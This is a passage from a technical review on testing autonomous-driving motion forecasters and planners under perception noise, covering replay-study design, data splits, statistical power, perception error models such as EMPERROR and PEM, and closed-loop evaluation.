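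In this example, the persistence of errors explains why the gain didn't carry over. The noise-trained version is 0.8 m better under independent noise, but only 0.1 m better when the errors persist. Missing agents make both versions worse by 0.3 m, so they don't change the difference between them. A developer would conclude that training needs persistent noise and that training with deleted agents is less urgent.

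The remaining 0.1 m gap between structured noise and real tracks must come from errors missing from the simulation, such as invented agents (false detections), reversed headings or mistakes shared by neighbouring cars. Invented agents would be sensible to add next. When Hanselmann and colleagues removed the part of their model that generates false detections, its mismatch with the real detector's precision rose from 0.038 to 0.051.

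If the noise-trained version also did much better under both kinds of structured noise but not on real tracks, neither persistence nor missing agents, as simulated, would explain the failure.

### Drives the detector has not seen

A detector may do better on the drives it was trained on than on new ones. MapTR, the map-drawing system that Xu and colleagues cite, did much better on its training drives, but the detectors in the PPT study located objects about equally well on training and new drives. They may still have missed fewer objects on the training drives.

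If there is a difference, it affects a replay study even when the test drives are new. Noise fitted on the detector's own training drives would be too small, and a forecaster trained on real tracks from those drives would learn from unusually clean ones. Hanselmann and colleagues avoided this by training their detectors on one part of the nuScenes training drives and collecting their errors on another part. They then tested everything on validation drives that none of the models had trained on. The same idea extends to a full replay study:

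| Drives | Use |
|---|---|
| Detector training | train the detector |
| Calibration | fit the noise and train any forecaster that learns from real tracks |
| Tuning | choose thresholds, noise settings and length of training |
| Test | run the frozen policies |

Splitting the data leaves fewer drives for training the detector, so it may miss more objects than it would in a finished product. Researchers could instead divide the training drives into, say, five groups and train five detectors, each on four of the groups. Each detector then processes only the group left out of its training. This yields tracks for every drive, but takes five times the computing and mixes the errors of five slightly different detectors.

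Separate drives can still cover the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that 79% of validation samples in nuScenes and 45% in Argoverse 2 were recorded within 5 m of a training sample. Training and testing MapTRv2, a newer version of MapTR, on separate areas lowered its score from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

The ranking of the mapping systems stayed largely the same when the training and test areas were separate, but some gains nearly disappeared. Training MapTRv2 on more frames from each nuScenes drive raised its score by up to 24.9 points with the original split, but by at most 0.7 points with separate areas. Streets shared between training and test data could therefore distort claims about absolute scores and training gains more than claims about ranking.

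Detectors are probably affected less than mapping systems, since parked and moving cars change between visits while the road doesn't. But a forecaster could memorize which way traffic usually turns at a particular junction. The study provides splits with separate training and test areas for both datasets, so a replay study can repeat its main comparison on them.

Pedestrian videos have the same problem. Da Silva Martins and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of each video, and those parts may even have shown some of the same people. Saadatnejad and colleagues instead kept each robot recording within one split.

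### Trackers that use later frames

A tracker that uses future frames produces tracks that no car could have while driving. Fong and colleagues note that the Waymo leaderboard lets entrants specify how many past and future frames their method uses. The official ranking for Waymo's 3D tracking challenge allows any number of past frames but no future ones. A researcher who picks a tracker from the full list has to check whether it uses future frames.

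To check whether any tracker uses later frames, one can cut the recording off at the moment of the forecast, run the tracker again and compare the result with the tracks from the full recording. If the software is deterministic, any difference in the tracks up to that moment means that the tracker used later frames, perhaps only to fill gaps or delete short tracks.

*TrackCast* (2026), which forecasts how points on the surface of moving objects will travel, made two such runs. It extracted tracks once from whole videos and once from the opening frames alone, and gave the forecasters only the second set.

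The true futures should come from annotations wherever they exist. A deployed robot can compare its forecasts only with its detector's later output, and that comparison may be misleading. *Scriboora* (2025) adapted a human pose forecaster to a detector's output. The error fell by 25.7% when measured against the detector's later output, and by 22.4% when measured against the true poses.

The distortion isn't always serious. *TrackCast* scored its forecasts of 300 computer-generated clips against both the true futures and extracted ones, and the comparison between methods came out the same. But curated driving datasets supply true futures, so a replay study that uses them has no reason to score against extracted ones.

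### Scoring the same agents

Distance scores can improve when a tracker misses the difficult agents, as happened when AgentFormer's miss rate fell slightly with ViP3D tracks. A replay study can prevent this because it includes every agent under every input. For each tracker, researchers list the true agents it found at the moment of the forecast, then compute minADE and minFDE for all five inputs using only those agents.

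Simulated misses randomly delete some of the agents on the list, but if the simulation is repeated 20 times with different random draws, nearly every agent will be present in at least one. Each agent's error is then its average over the draws in which it was present. Independent and persistent noise also need repeated draws, because a single unlucky draw could decide a close comparison.

To compare two trackers, the study needs the set of agents that both found. This set can be small, and it over-represents nearby, clearly visible cars. The study should report the set's size and the forecasting average precision over all true agents, including those that no tracker found.

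A detector can also miss an agent because its sensors had no view of it. According to Fong and colleagues, nuScenes includes objects that reflected lidar or radar but don't appear in any camera image, which is unfair to camera-only systems. Counting these objects separately would show how many of a camera-only system's misses were avoidable.

The matching rule has to be the same for every input. Xu and colleagues matched tracks to objects by current position, which misses tracks that were following another car until shortly before. If researchers also record the match at every past frame, they can report how often part of a history belonged to the wrong object, and whether agents with such histories account for most of the forecasting error.

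### Several trackers, and no tuning on the test

A result from one tracker may depend on the kinds of errors that tracker makes. AgentFormer did far worse with tracks from MUTR3D than with tracks from ViP3D, although their position errors were similar. Da Silva Martins and colleagues used BoT-SORT in their main tests and reported results for a second tracker, ByteTrack, in a supplement. Saadatnejad and colleagues gave every forecaster tracks from the same detector and tracker, so the forecasters can be compared with each other, but the study doesn't show how they would do with a different detector or tracker.

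A reasonable minimum is three perception systems, one using lidar, one using cameras and one using both. Researchers should fit the noise to one system and test on all three. If noise training helps only on the tracks of the system it was fitted to, it may still be useful to a company that uses that system, but it isn't a general remedy. Three systems are too few for their average to support a claim about all trackers, so researchers should report the results for each system separately.

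Noise settings can also overfit to the test data. If Xu and colleagues chose the share of shifted positions on the same validation drives they used for the final results, those results are slightly too good. If three settings work equally well and their measured scores differ only by chance, the best score will be too high by about 0.85 standard errors on average. This matters when the reported changes in average precision are as small as 0.007.

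Tuning on separate drives avoids fitting the settings to the test data. *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* similarly fitted its detection rules on 1,147 videos that appear in none of its test sets, and left the perception software at its released settings. Waymo limits tuning against its test set by accepting only three test submissions every 30 days.

### How many scenes?

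A test on 3,000 agents sounds large, but agents in one scene aren't independent. They share the same junction, weather and sensor view, and often react to one another. If the correlation between the errors of two agents in the same scene is $r$, and each scene has $a$ agents, then $n$ agents carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (a-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. For 3,000 agents in 150 scenes, the size of the nuScenes validation set, $a$ is 20. With a correlation of 0.2 the divisor is 4.8, so the 3,000 agents count as 625.

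More agents per scene would hardly help. With 40 agents in each of the 150 scenes, the effective number rises only to 682, and adding still more agents to those scenes could never raise it above 750. Doubling the number of scenes instead would double the effective number from 625 to 1,250. The robot dataset of Saadatnejad and colleagues has 54 recordings. With the same correlation, they would be equivalent to at most 270 independent people, however crowded they are.

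Scenes may not be independent either. According to Fong and colleagues, the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes come from 83 recording sessions, or about 12 per session. Scenes from one session can share weather, time of day and neighbourhood.

The effective number of agents determines how small a gain the study can detect. Suppose the difference in minFDE between two versions of a forecaster varies from agent to agent with a standard deviation of 2 m. Treating 3,000 agents as independent gives a 95% margin of error of ±0.07 m for the mean difference, but with 625 effective agents the margin is ±0.16 m. Treating the agents as independent would therefore make a measured gain of 0.1 m look convincing when it could easily be due to chance.

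These margins apply to differences within agents, which replay can measure because both versions forecast the same agents. Suppose each version's errors have a standard deviation of 4 m and the two versions' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The difference then has a standard deviation of 1.8 m. If the versions ran on separate sets of agents, the standard deviation would be 5.7 m, and the study would need about ten times as many agents for the same precision.

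Showing that a gain is absent takes more data than failing to find one. These estimates assume the same standard deviation of 2 m, 20 agents per scene and a correlation of 0.2. If there is no gain, a study with about 130 scenes has an 80% chance of showing that any difference is smaller than 0.25 m, at the usual 5% error rate. To have the same chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.1 m, the study needs about 820 scenes, more than five times the nuScenes validation set.

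The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. It could be lower for differences between two forecasters, because a hard scene raises the errors of both. Researchers can estimate it on the tuning drives before deciding how many test scenes they need.

The final analysis doesn't need the formula, because resampling by scene accounts for the correlation. The computer draws 150 scenes at random from the original 150, allowing repeats and keeping all the agents in each scene together. It then recalculates every score, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

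This also works for average precision and for the share of the gap closed, which aren't simple averages over agents. Forecasts of the same car at successive moments stay together too. Resampling whole recording sessions is safer if the test covers enough of them, but with only a dozen, the interval becomes unreliable.

*TrackCast* computed this kind of interval by resampling its test windows. A driving study would have to resample windows from the same drive as a group.

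### How many forecasters?

More scenes make each forecaster's score more precise, but a claim about ranking also depends on the number of forecasters. Five forecasters can be ranked in 120 orders. The rank correlation between the synthetic and real tests is at least 0.9 only if their orders are identical or differ by one swap of neighbours, which is true for five of the 120. Another five orders give −0.9 or lower. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would therefore occur with a probability of 10/120, a two-sided p-value of about 0.08.

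With four forecasters, even a perfect match has a p-value of 0.08. Liu and colleagues tested six pedestrian forecasters and found a correlation of 0.89 between simulated and real views, which gives a p-value of 0.03. With ten forecasters, a correlation of about 0.65 is enough to reach 0.05.

Such a p-value says only that the rankings are probably related. Separating robustness from general accuracy takes many more models.

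Related models also provide less evidence about ranking than their number suggests. Salehi and colleagues tested five forecasters, but two of them, DeMo and its extension DeMo++, are likely to do well or badly together. A study of ranking should include different designs, not just many versions of one network.

The scene resampling can show how stable each ranking is. If two forecasters swap places in 40% of the resamples, neither their order in the full test nor a high rank correlation that depends on it means much.

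### What to record and release

The most useful release is a table with one row for each combination of agent, input, policy and random draw. Each row should give the agent's scene, recording session, class, distance and visibility, whether the tracker found it, and the forecast errors. Others could then change the matching limit, leave out distant agents or resample by session without running any network, which they couldn't do with average scores alone.

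The tracks themselves should be public as well, including the unmatched ones with their confidences. Otherwise, nobody can test a new forecaster on the same input without rebuilding the detector and tracker. The release also needs:

- the lists of drives in each split,
- the weights and settings of every policy,
- the fitted noise parameters and random seeds,
- the software versions, and
- the delay between the sensor reading and the finished track.

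A replay that ignores time stamps leaves out the position error caused by delay. If a track arrives 0.2 seconds late and the software doesn't correct for it, a car moving at 10 m/s is already 2 m past its reported position.

### Has anyone run such a study?

No published study appears to meet the whole protocol. The closest ones each lack something important:

| Study | Real input | Synthetic noise | Main gaps |
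|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | seven detection and tracking systems | position shifts of up to 2 m, not fitted | no matched noise, one result per condition |
| Da Silva Martins and colleagues | mainly one tracker | persistent noise fitted to a tracker | no clean test of the same policies, no missing agents |
| Hanselmann and colleagues | three detectors, no tracker | several fitted error models | a separate planner for each detector |
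| Saadatnejad and colleagues | one detector and tracker | none | no synthetic comparison |
| Salehi and colleagues | none | distance-based and message noise | no real tracks |

A first version would need little new material. Salehi and colleagues chose their five forecasters because the trained weights were public, so those forecasters could serve as the frozen policies. The annotated drives in the Argoverse 2 sensor dataset last 15 seconds on average, which is long enough for the 5 seconds of history the forecasters need and the 6 seconds they predict. The Valeo4Cast team has already run a detector and tracker on those drives. The format control would be particularly important because the forecasters were trained on tracks from a different part of Argoverse 2, which were processed differently.

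Salehi and colleagues have also released their noisy training tracks. Someone could retrain one version of DeMo++ on these tracks and another on the clean originals, then replay both on real tracks. With about 150 validation drives, the study could probably detect a gain of a quarter of a metre. Five forecasters would be too few to settle whether the noise test ranks models correctly.

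## How can perception noise be tested when the vehicle's actions change what it sees?

If the policy brakes for a phantom car during a replay, the next frame is still one that was recorded by a vehicle that didn't brake. Replay can therefore measure how wrong a forecast is, but not what happens after the vehicle reacts to it.

A team can include perception noise in closed-loop testing, where the vehicle's actions change what it sees, in three ways. It can drive a real vehicle, but this is slow and sometimes dangerous, and no situation repeats exactly. It can run the real detector on simulated images or lidar scans, but the simulation may cause some of the detector's errors. Or it can leave out the sensors and use a perception error model, which turns the true positions in the simulator into detections with realistic errors.

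### How well do open-loop scores predict driving?

If open-loop scores predicted driving well, none of this would be necessary. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with 82 versions of TransFuser, a network that plans a path directly from camera images and, in some versions, lidar. They measured each version's errors on recorded drives. Then they let it drive 36 routes, averaging 1.5 km, in the simulator CARLA. The main closed-loop result was the driving score

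$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i$$

where $R_i$ is the share of route $i$ that the vehicle completed and $P_i$ is a penalty factor for collisions and traffic violations.

Two offline scores had done well in an earlier, simpler study. One measures how often the predicted and true steering fall into different coarse ranges, and the other measures how often the steering error exceeds a tenth of the true angle. They correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56, while the best existing score reached about 0.61.

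Aich and colleagues raised this correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors made when the network was uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty, they ran the network several times with random parts switched off and measured how much its output varied. Using several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80 but took more computation. But when a small remote-controlled car drove longer routes across a pedestrian plaza, the unweighted error predicted the driving score better than the weighted error.

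The 82 versions are less varied than one might expect from so many, because they differ only in the image network, sensors, training time and how much of the network was switched off during the test. Switching off parts of a network should worsen both its offline and driving scores, which would tend to raise the correlation between them, so the low correlations are more striking.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher correlation, 0.83, between the open-loop and closed-loop scores of 83 planners in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives. To compute the open-loop score, they simulated each planned path for a few seconds and checked for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, rather than measuring the distance to a human driver's path. The planners also ranged from simple constant-motion formulas to some of the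 best nuPlan planners, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Aich and colleagues tested a similar score in CARLA and found a weaker correlation than on nuPlan, so the correlation probably depends on the simulator too.

### Testing near the recorded path

Cao and colleagues then added a second stage, which brought the correlation to 0.89. They call the method pseudo-simulation, and it works as follows.

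Before any planner runs, the team takes the point where the human driver was after four seconds and places alternative starting points around it, up to 2 m to either side and at 5 m intervals along the road. Software reconstructs the scene from the recording and renders what the cameras would have recorded from each point. The planner first plans four seconds ahead from the real recording. It then plans again from each alternative point, and the points closest to where its first plan ended count most:

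$$w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x^i$ is an alternative starting point and $\hat{x}$ is the end of the first plan. With the default $\sigma^2$ of 0.1 and distances in metres, a point 0.5 m away gets 29% of the weight of an exact match, and a point 1 m away gets less than 1%. The final score is the product of the first-stage score and the weighted average of the second-stage scores. Computing this score takes about 13 runs of the planner per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop simulation.

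All 83 planners in the correlation test received the true positions of other road users, so the correlation of 0.89 doesn't show that pseudo-simulation predicts how well planners drive under perception noise. Cao and colleagues also don't claim that it predicts how well they drive on real roads.

The method could supply such noise, because a detector can process the rendered images. Another test in the paper shows the difficulty. When a camera-based planner trained on real images ran on rendered copies of the original views, the overlap between its map of the surroundings and the true one fell from 46.0% to 37.6%, so the rendering itself caused perception errors. The planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. From the alternative starting points, the overlap was about the same (36.9%), but the planning score fell to 44.2. In this test, being off the human driver's path harmed planning far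 more than poorer perception did.

### Replacing the detector with an error model

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define a perception error model as an approximation of the sensors and perception software together:

$$\text{PEM}(W) \approx \tilde{W} = W + E$$

$W$ is the list of true objects around the vehicle, $\tilde{W}$ is the list that the perception system outputs, and $E$ is every difference between them, including missing objects. The driving software receives $\tilde{W}$ and reacts to it. When the vehicle brakes, the simulator updates $W$, and the error model produces new errors for the new situation.

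Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) argue in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* that a simulation can leave out the images, because a simulated street doesn't have to look real as long as the simulated perception system fails in the same situations as the real one. This depends on describing each situation well enough. If a detector often misses cars in low sun and the model simulating it has no input for the sun, the model will spread those misses over all kinds of weather.

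Piazzoni and colleagues say a model of perception errors should include four influences: where the object is relative to the vehicle, the object's own properties, whether something hides it, and how errors develop over time. They consider a model valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real perception system. Checking this for a model fitted to real data takes physical tests. They say that checking only whether the errors have the right size and distribution is simpler but arguably less effective.

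Their own model divides the surroundings into cells by direction, distance and visibility. In each cell, a two-state Markov chain like the one described earlier determines whether the system detects an object, and the model draws the errors in the object's distance and direction from a normal distribution. They fitted three versions to nuScenes using the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system. One version used a front camera, one used lidar, and one used camera, lidar and radar together. Apollo's planner then drove three simulated scenarios 500 times with each version.

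When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the vehicle came within 1 m of them in 99.2% of the runs with the camera version and in none with the other two. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, so comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem. But it got the pedestrian's position so wrong that the planner didn't identify the danger.

The size of the effect is less certain. Piazzoni and colleagues matched detections to objects up to 10 m away, while Xu and colleagues allowed only 2 m, so some of the position errors here would count as a miss and a false detection under the 2 m limit. The model also draws a new position error in every frame, which may make the pedestrian appear to jump around more than it would with a real detector.

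### Fixed Gaussian noise in a closed loop

*PEM* could not compare its simulated drives with drives that used the real perception system. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) made that comparison inside CARLA, which can simulate lidar scans. They ran PIXOR, a lidar detector, on these scans and trained a small network to imitate it. The network receives each object's position, speed, size and how much of it is hidden from view. It outputs a probability of detection and a normal distribution for the detected position.

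In the first test, the vehicle follows a car that suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car ahead. The table shows how the vehicle braked with each kind of input and how far it was, on average, from its position in the run with the actual detector.

| Input to the planner | Strongest braking | Time of strongest braking | Distance from the detector run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR detector | 100% | 13.5 s | – |
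| Imitation by the network | 100% | 13.5 s | 0.40 m |
| True positions, with simulated misses | 52% | 15.8 s | 1.6 m |
| Fixed noise on positions and speeds | 38% | 19.0 s | 4.9 m |
| True positions | 9% | 19.9 s | 4.9 m |

Sadeghi and colleagues fitted the fixed noise to the detector's measured errors, using a Gaussian distribution for position. With this noise, the vehicle's path differed from its path under perfect perception by only 0.15 m on average. With the detector itself, the vehicle detected the parked car late and braked as hard as it could. Position noise can't produce that behaviour, because the planner always receives a position for the car, even if it is inaccurate.

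Simulating missed detections brought the drive closer to the real one, but the timing of the misses mattered. On the test drives, the simpler model of misses found only 24% of the objects, compared with 48% for the detector and 53% for the imitation network. The scenario also suits this comparison because the danger comes from detecting a car too late. Position noise might matter more when the vehicle follows another car closely.

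The second test covered many more kinds of traffic and used a different lidar detector, CenterPoint. The vehicle had 60 collisions with other vehicles with the detector, 63 with the imitation and 23 with true positions. The imitation was less accurate on other measures. With the detector, the median time between collisions was 41 seconds and the vehicle completed 82% of its routes on average, compared with 63 seconds and 94% with the imitation. The detector sometimes misidentified street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner, while the imitation never produces false objects.

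These results show that an error model can reproduce a detector's effect on driving without rendering sensor data, in about a twentieth of the computing time. But PIXOR ran on simulated scans, so the results don't show whether an error model fitted to a detector on real roads would do as well.

### How long misses last

Innes and Ramamoorthy give an example of why crashes caused by perception errors are hard to simulate. If a detector misses an obstacle in 1% of images, and a crash requires a full second of misses at 20 images a second, the probability is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, so no team could run enough simulations to observe one.

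The calculation assumes that the misses are independent. Suppose the detector still misses 1% of images overall, but has a 90% chance of missing the obstacle again after each miss. The probability of missing it throughout a given second is then

$$0.01 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 0.0014$$

or about one in 740. That raises the rate of crashes by a factor of more than $10^{37}$.

This affects their own result too. They trained an error model on a camera detector's output for separate photographs from KITTI, and used it in a simulation where the car ahead brakes suddenly. To find crashes efficiently, they made misses more likely in dangerous moments, then corrected for this by weighting each run by how probable it was under the original model. Of 100 such runs, 52 ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability after weighting was about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. The model treats each miss as independent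 of the last, given the car's distance, type, angle and visibility. If a real detector kept missing the same car for some other reason, crashes could be far more frequent.

### How EMPERROR produces errors

The models so far treat each object separately and can't invent one. EMPERROR, the error model of Hanselmann and colleagues, processes the whole scene at once. It produces one frame of detections in four steps:

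1. It turns each true object into a hypothesis, a list of numbers that describes a possible detection. It adds 128 further hypotheses that don't correspond to any object and can become false detections.
2. A transformer network compares the hypotheses with one another and with the map. This lets it take account of, for example, a lorry that hides a car or a row of parked cars.
3. For each hypothesis, the network outputs a normal distribution over 32 hidden numbers, and the program draws a value for each. These numbers represent the part of the error that the scene doesn't determine, so a new draw gives a different set of plausible errors.
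4. A second transformer combines the hypotheses with the hidden numbers and outputs boxes with positions, sizes, headings, speeds and confidences. The program discards boxes with a confidence below 0.2. If it discards the box for a true object, the model has missed that object.

In symbols, the probability of a set of detections $\hat{B}$ in a scene with true objects $S$ and map $M$ is

$$P(\hat{B} \mid S, M) = \int P(\hat{B} \mid S, M, Z)\, P(Z \mid S, M)\, dZ$$

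where $Z$ stands for all the hidden numbers. Nobody can calculate this integral directly, so training uses an additional network that also receives the real detector's output for the scene. This network chooses hidden numbers from which the second transformer can reconstruct the real detections. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for any difference between this network's distribution and the one from step 3. Once the two are similar, the additional network is no longer needed, and the model can generate errors from the true scene alone.

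Hanselmann and colleagues trained a separate EMPERROR model to imitate each of three camera detectors. DETR3D uses images from a single moment, while BEVFormer and StreamPETR also use earlier ones. The comparison measures the area between the detector's and the model's curves, which show how precision and the average errors change as the confidence threshold falls. A smaller area means a closer imitation. The per-object network in the table also receives each object's visibility.

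| Detector | Error model | Precision | Position | Heading | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Fixed Gaussian | 0.082 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.601 |
| DETR3D | Per-object network | 0.061 | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.204 |
| DETR3D | EMPERROR | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| BEVFormer | Per-object network | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.076 | 0.145 |
| BEVFormer | EMPERROR | 0.046 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| StreamPETR | Per-object network | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
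| StreamPETR | EMPERROR | 0.056 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.046 |

DETR3D is the only detector with a fixed Gaussian for comparison. EMPERROR imitated DETR3D's position errors much better than the Gaussian did and roughly halved the mismatch in precision. For the other two detectors, BEVFormer and StreamPETR, EMPERROR improved on the per-object network most clearly in imitating speed errors. It also imitated position errors much better for BEVFormer, but only slightly better for StreamPETR. Its imitation of heading errors hardly improved for any of the three detectors.

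### Testing a planner on imitated detections

Hanselmann and colleagues then gave a planner real and imitated detections for the same nuScenes scenes. The planner was a transformer trained on human driving to plan three seconds ahead. For the ordinary imitation, they set the hidden numbers to their most likely values. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which the planned path would hit another road user.

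A program also searched for the worst plausible errors. It started from the most likely hidden numbers and changed them step by step to bring the planned path closer to other road users. It could move each number by at most one, two or three standard deviations.

| Detector | Real detections | Imitated detections | Worst within 1 SD | Worst within 2 SD | Worst within 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
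| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The imitated detections led to nearly the same collision rate as the real ones for all three detectors, which supports using EMPERROR as a substitute for the real detectors. The worst errors raised the collision rate by up to 85% compared with ordinary imitated detections, mostly by making the planner accelerate or brake at the wrong moment.

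The 85% measures how much harm plausible errors can do but doesn't estimate how often they will do it. It is also hard to judge whether all the errors are plausible. Each hidden number stays within three standard deviations of its mean, but a scene contains thousands of these numbers, and it is very unlikely that many would be far from their means at once. The search penalizes improbable combinations, and Hanselmann and colleagues checked that the harmful errors were no larger than DETR3D's real ones. The check rules out unrealistically large errors, but an unlikely combination of ordinary ones could still pass.

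The test can't show whether robustness carries over from clean training, because the team trained a separate planner on each detector's output. So the planners had already learned from the kind of errors they encountered in the test.

The test was also open-loop, so braking for a false detection didn't affect what the planner saw next. EMPERROR is fast enough for closed-loop testing, at about 190 scenes a second on an older graphics card, but it has no memory of the previous frame. If its hidden variables were drawn at random in every frame, a false car could appear and disappear ten times a second. Always using their most likely values would make errors last as long as the scene stayed similar, but would remove the model's random variation. A closed-loop version would need hidden variables that change gradually between frames.

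### Noise on the controls instead of the tracks

Two closed-loop studies from 2026 tested planners under noise, but neither used errors from a real detector.

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added noise to the vehicle's own acceleration and steering commands in nuPlan, while the planners received the true positions of everything around them. The noise was either independent at each step or followed the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process described earlier, with a time constant of half a second. The table gives scores out of 100 at the highest noise level, averaged over three runs, with other vehicles following their recorded paths.

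| Planner | Type | No noise | Independent noise | Persistent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | imitation, with rules added | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

Persistent noise hurt the imitation planners more than independent noise did, most clearly for PlanTF. The 10.5-point difference for the Diffusion Planner is less certain because its scores varied by about 7.5 points between runs. CaRL's scores fell little under either kind of noise, perhaps because reinforcement learning had exposed it to its own mistakes during training.

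The persistent noise was also smaller. Canevaro and colleagues used the same $\sigma$ for both kinds, but their settings gave the persistent error a standard deviation of only about $\sigma/2$. It does more harm because its effects add up. If the planner didn't correct them, independent acceleration errors drawn ten times a second at the highest noise level would change the vehicle's speed by about 0.9 m/s over four seconds, while persistent errors would change it by about 1.4 m/s.

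The effect is reversed for forecasters, because independent position errors distort apparent speed more than persistent errors of the same size. We can therefore infer little about noise on the tracks from a result about noise on the controls, even when both follow the same formula.

Canevaro and colleagues also note that in any simulation built on one vehicle's recordings, a planner that leaves the recorded path may enter an area that was hidden from the original vehicle. The simulator shows no cars or people there, even if some were present. To avoid this, they built a second set of scenarios from drone recordings, which show the whole scene from above. Such recordings also suit perception error models, which require data on every object the vehicle might fail to detect.

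The other study, by Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), tests REINS, a planner that chooses manoeuvres such as changing lane or slowing down. The planner uses rules written by a language model and checked against a learned model of traffic. In the main tests, every planner received exact speeds and distances, and Cui and colleagues state that errors from occlusion, tracking and maps are outside the study's scope.

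A smaller test added 2.5% to 10% noise to the observations and dropped 5% of frames. The share of simulated episodes with a collision rose to at most 8.14% for REINS and 19.87% for Plan-R1, the best competing planner. On the highway scenario without noise, the shares were 5.67% and 12.83%. Relative to those shares, collisions rose by up to 44% for REINS and 55% for Plan-R1, so most of REINS's advantage under noise was also present without it.

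Dropping frames was also a mild test. If the program dropped each frame independently, even gaps of two frames (0.4 seconds) would be rare.

### What an error model must reproduce

The table compares the error models on the properties that mattered in these tests.

| Error model | Misses depend on the situation | Memory of earlier misses | False objects | Compared with the detector by its effect on driving |
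|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piazzoni and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Innes and Ramamoorthy | yes | no | no | no |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes, in closed loop with simulated lidar |
| Hanselmann and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes, in open loop with real images |

An error model needs four properties before its closed-loop results can stand for a real detector's, and none of these models has all four. Its misses must occur in the right situations and last as long as real ones, because both determine when the vehicle brakes. Its false objects must persist as a real detector's do. Its errors must also change with the vehicle's viewpoint. If the vehicle slows down and a hedge no longer hides a car, the model should usually detect the car soon afterwards.

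To test a motion forecaster, the model should imitate only the detector, and the real tracker should run on the imitated detections. The tracker will then produce late starts, broken tracks and identity switches itself, so these need no separate model. It will also carry its past errors forward as the drive changes. This works only if the imitated detections have realistic confidences and persistence, because the tracker starts and ends tracks based on both.

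An error model can reproduce a forecaster's average error and still exaggerate the gain from training with synthetic noise. Researchers can check for this by replaying recorded drives. They run two versions of the forecaster, one trained with synthetic noise and one without, on both the real tracks and the tracks the error model generates for the same drives. If the gains agree, the error model is ready for closed-loop testing.

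An error model that passes that check can still be unreliable in the most dangerous situations. Researchers fit error models to recordings of careful human drivers, who rarely come within a metre or two of a pedestrian at speed. A policy that reacts late can get that close in simulation, where the model has been fitted to few or no examples. The model of Piazzoni and colleagues, for instance, fills cells that contain no data with the average of neighbouring cells. The errors it simulates just before a collision may therefore be little more than guesses, and testing them requires a real vehicle on a closed track, with dummies in place of pedestrians.

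## How should a failure to transfer be reported?

If training a forecaster with synthetic noise helps under that noise but seems to do nothing on real tracks, the training may be useless on real tracks, or the test may have been too small to detect a useful gain. To distinguish these cases, a team has to report the gain for each tracker with an interval around it, and compare the interval with a margin chosen before the test.

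### Four outcomes

Write the gain on real tracks as

$$g = E_{\text{real}}(f) - E_{\text{real}}(f^+)$$

which is the error of a forecaster trained without noise minus the error of the same forecaster trained with it. A positive $g$ means that noise training helped. The margin $\delta$ is the largest gain or loss that is still too small to matter. The table uses invented intervals for $g$, in metres of minFDE, and a margin of 0.08 m.

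| Outcome | Interval for the gain | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | −0.03 to +0.05 | any gain or harm is smaller than the margin |
| Negative transfer | −0.30 to −0.10 | noise training made the forecasts worse |
| Partial transfer | +0.12 to +0.28 | noise training helped, but less than under synthetic noise |
| Inconclusive | −0.21 to +0.24 | a useful gain and serious harm are both possible |

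An interval from +0.02 to +0.06 excludes zero but lies inside the margin. The gain is real but negligible, so the result still counts as no transfer. An interval from −0.12 to −0.02 indicates negative transfer, though the harm may be too small to matter.

To call a gain on real tracks partial, the team also has to compare it with the gain under synthetic noise. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap under synthetic noise and 25% on real tracks would show partial transfer, provided the difference between the two percentages is larger than chance would explain.

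A result can also be partial because it holds only in some conditions. In a camera-tracking study, Thomas and colleagues reported that the ranking carried over in two of three weather and light conditions, but said they were not claiming that synthetic and real tests are equivalent. For forecasters, the same approach means naming the trackers with which the gain appeared and those with which it didn't.

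### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

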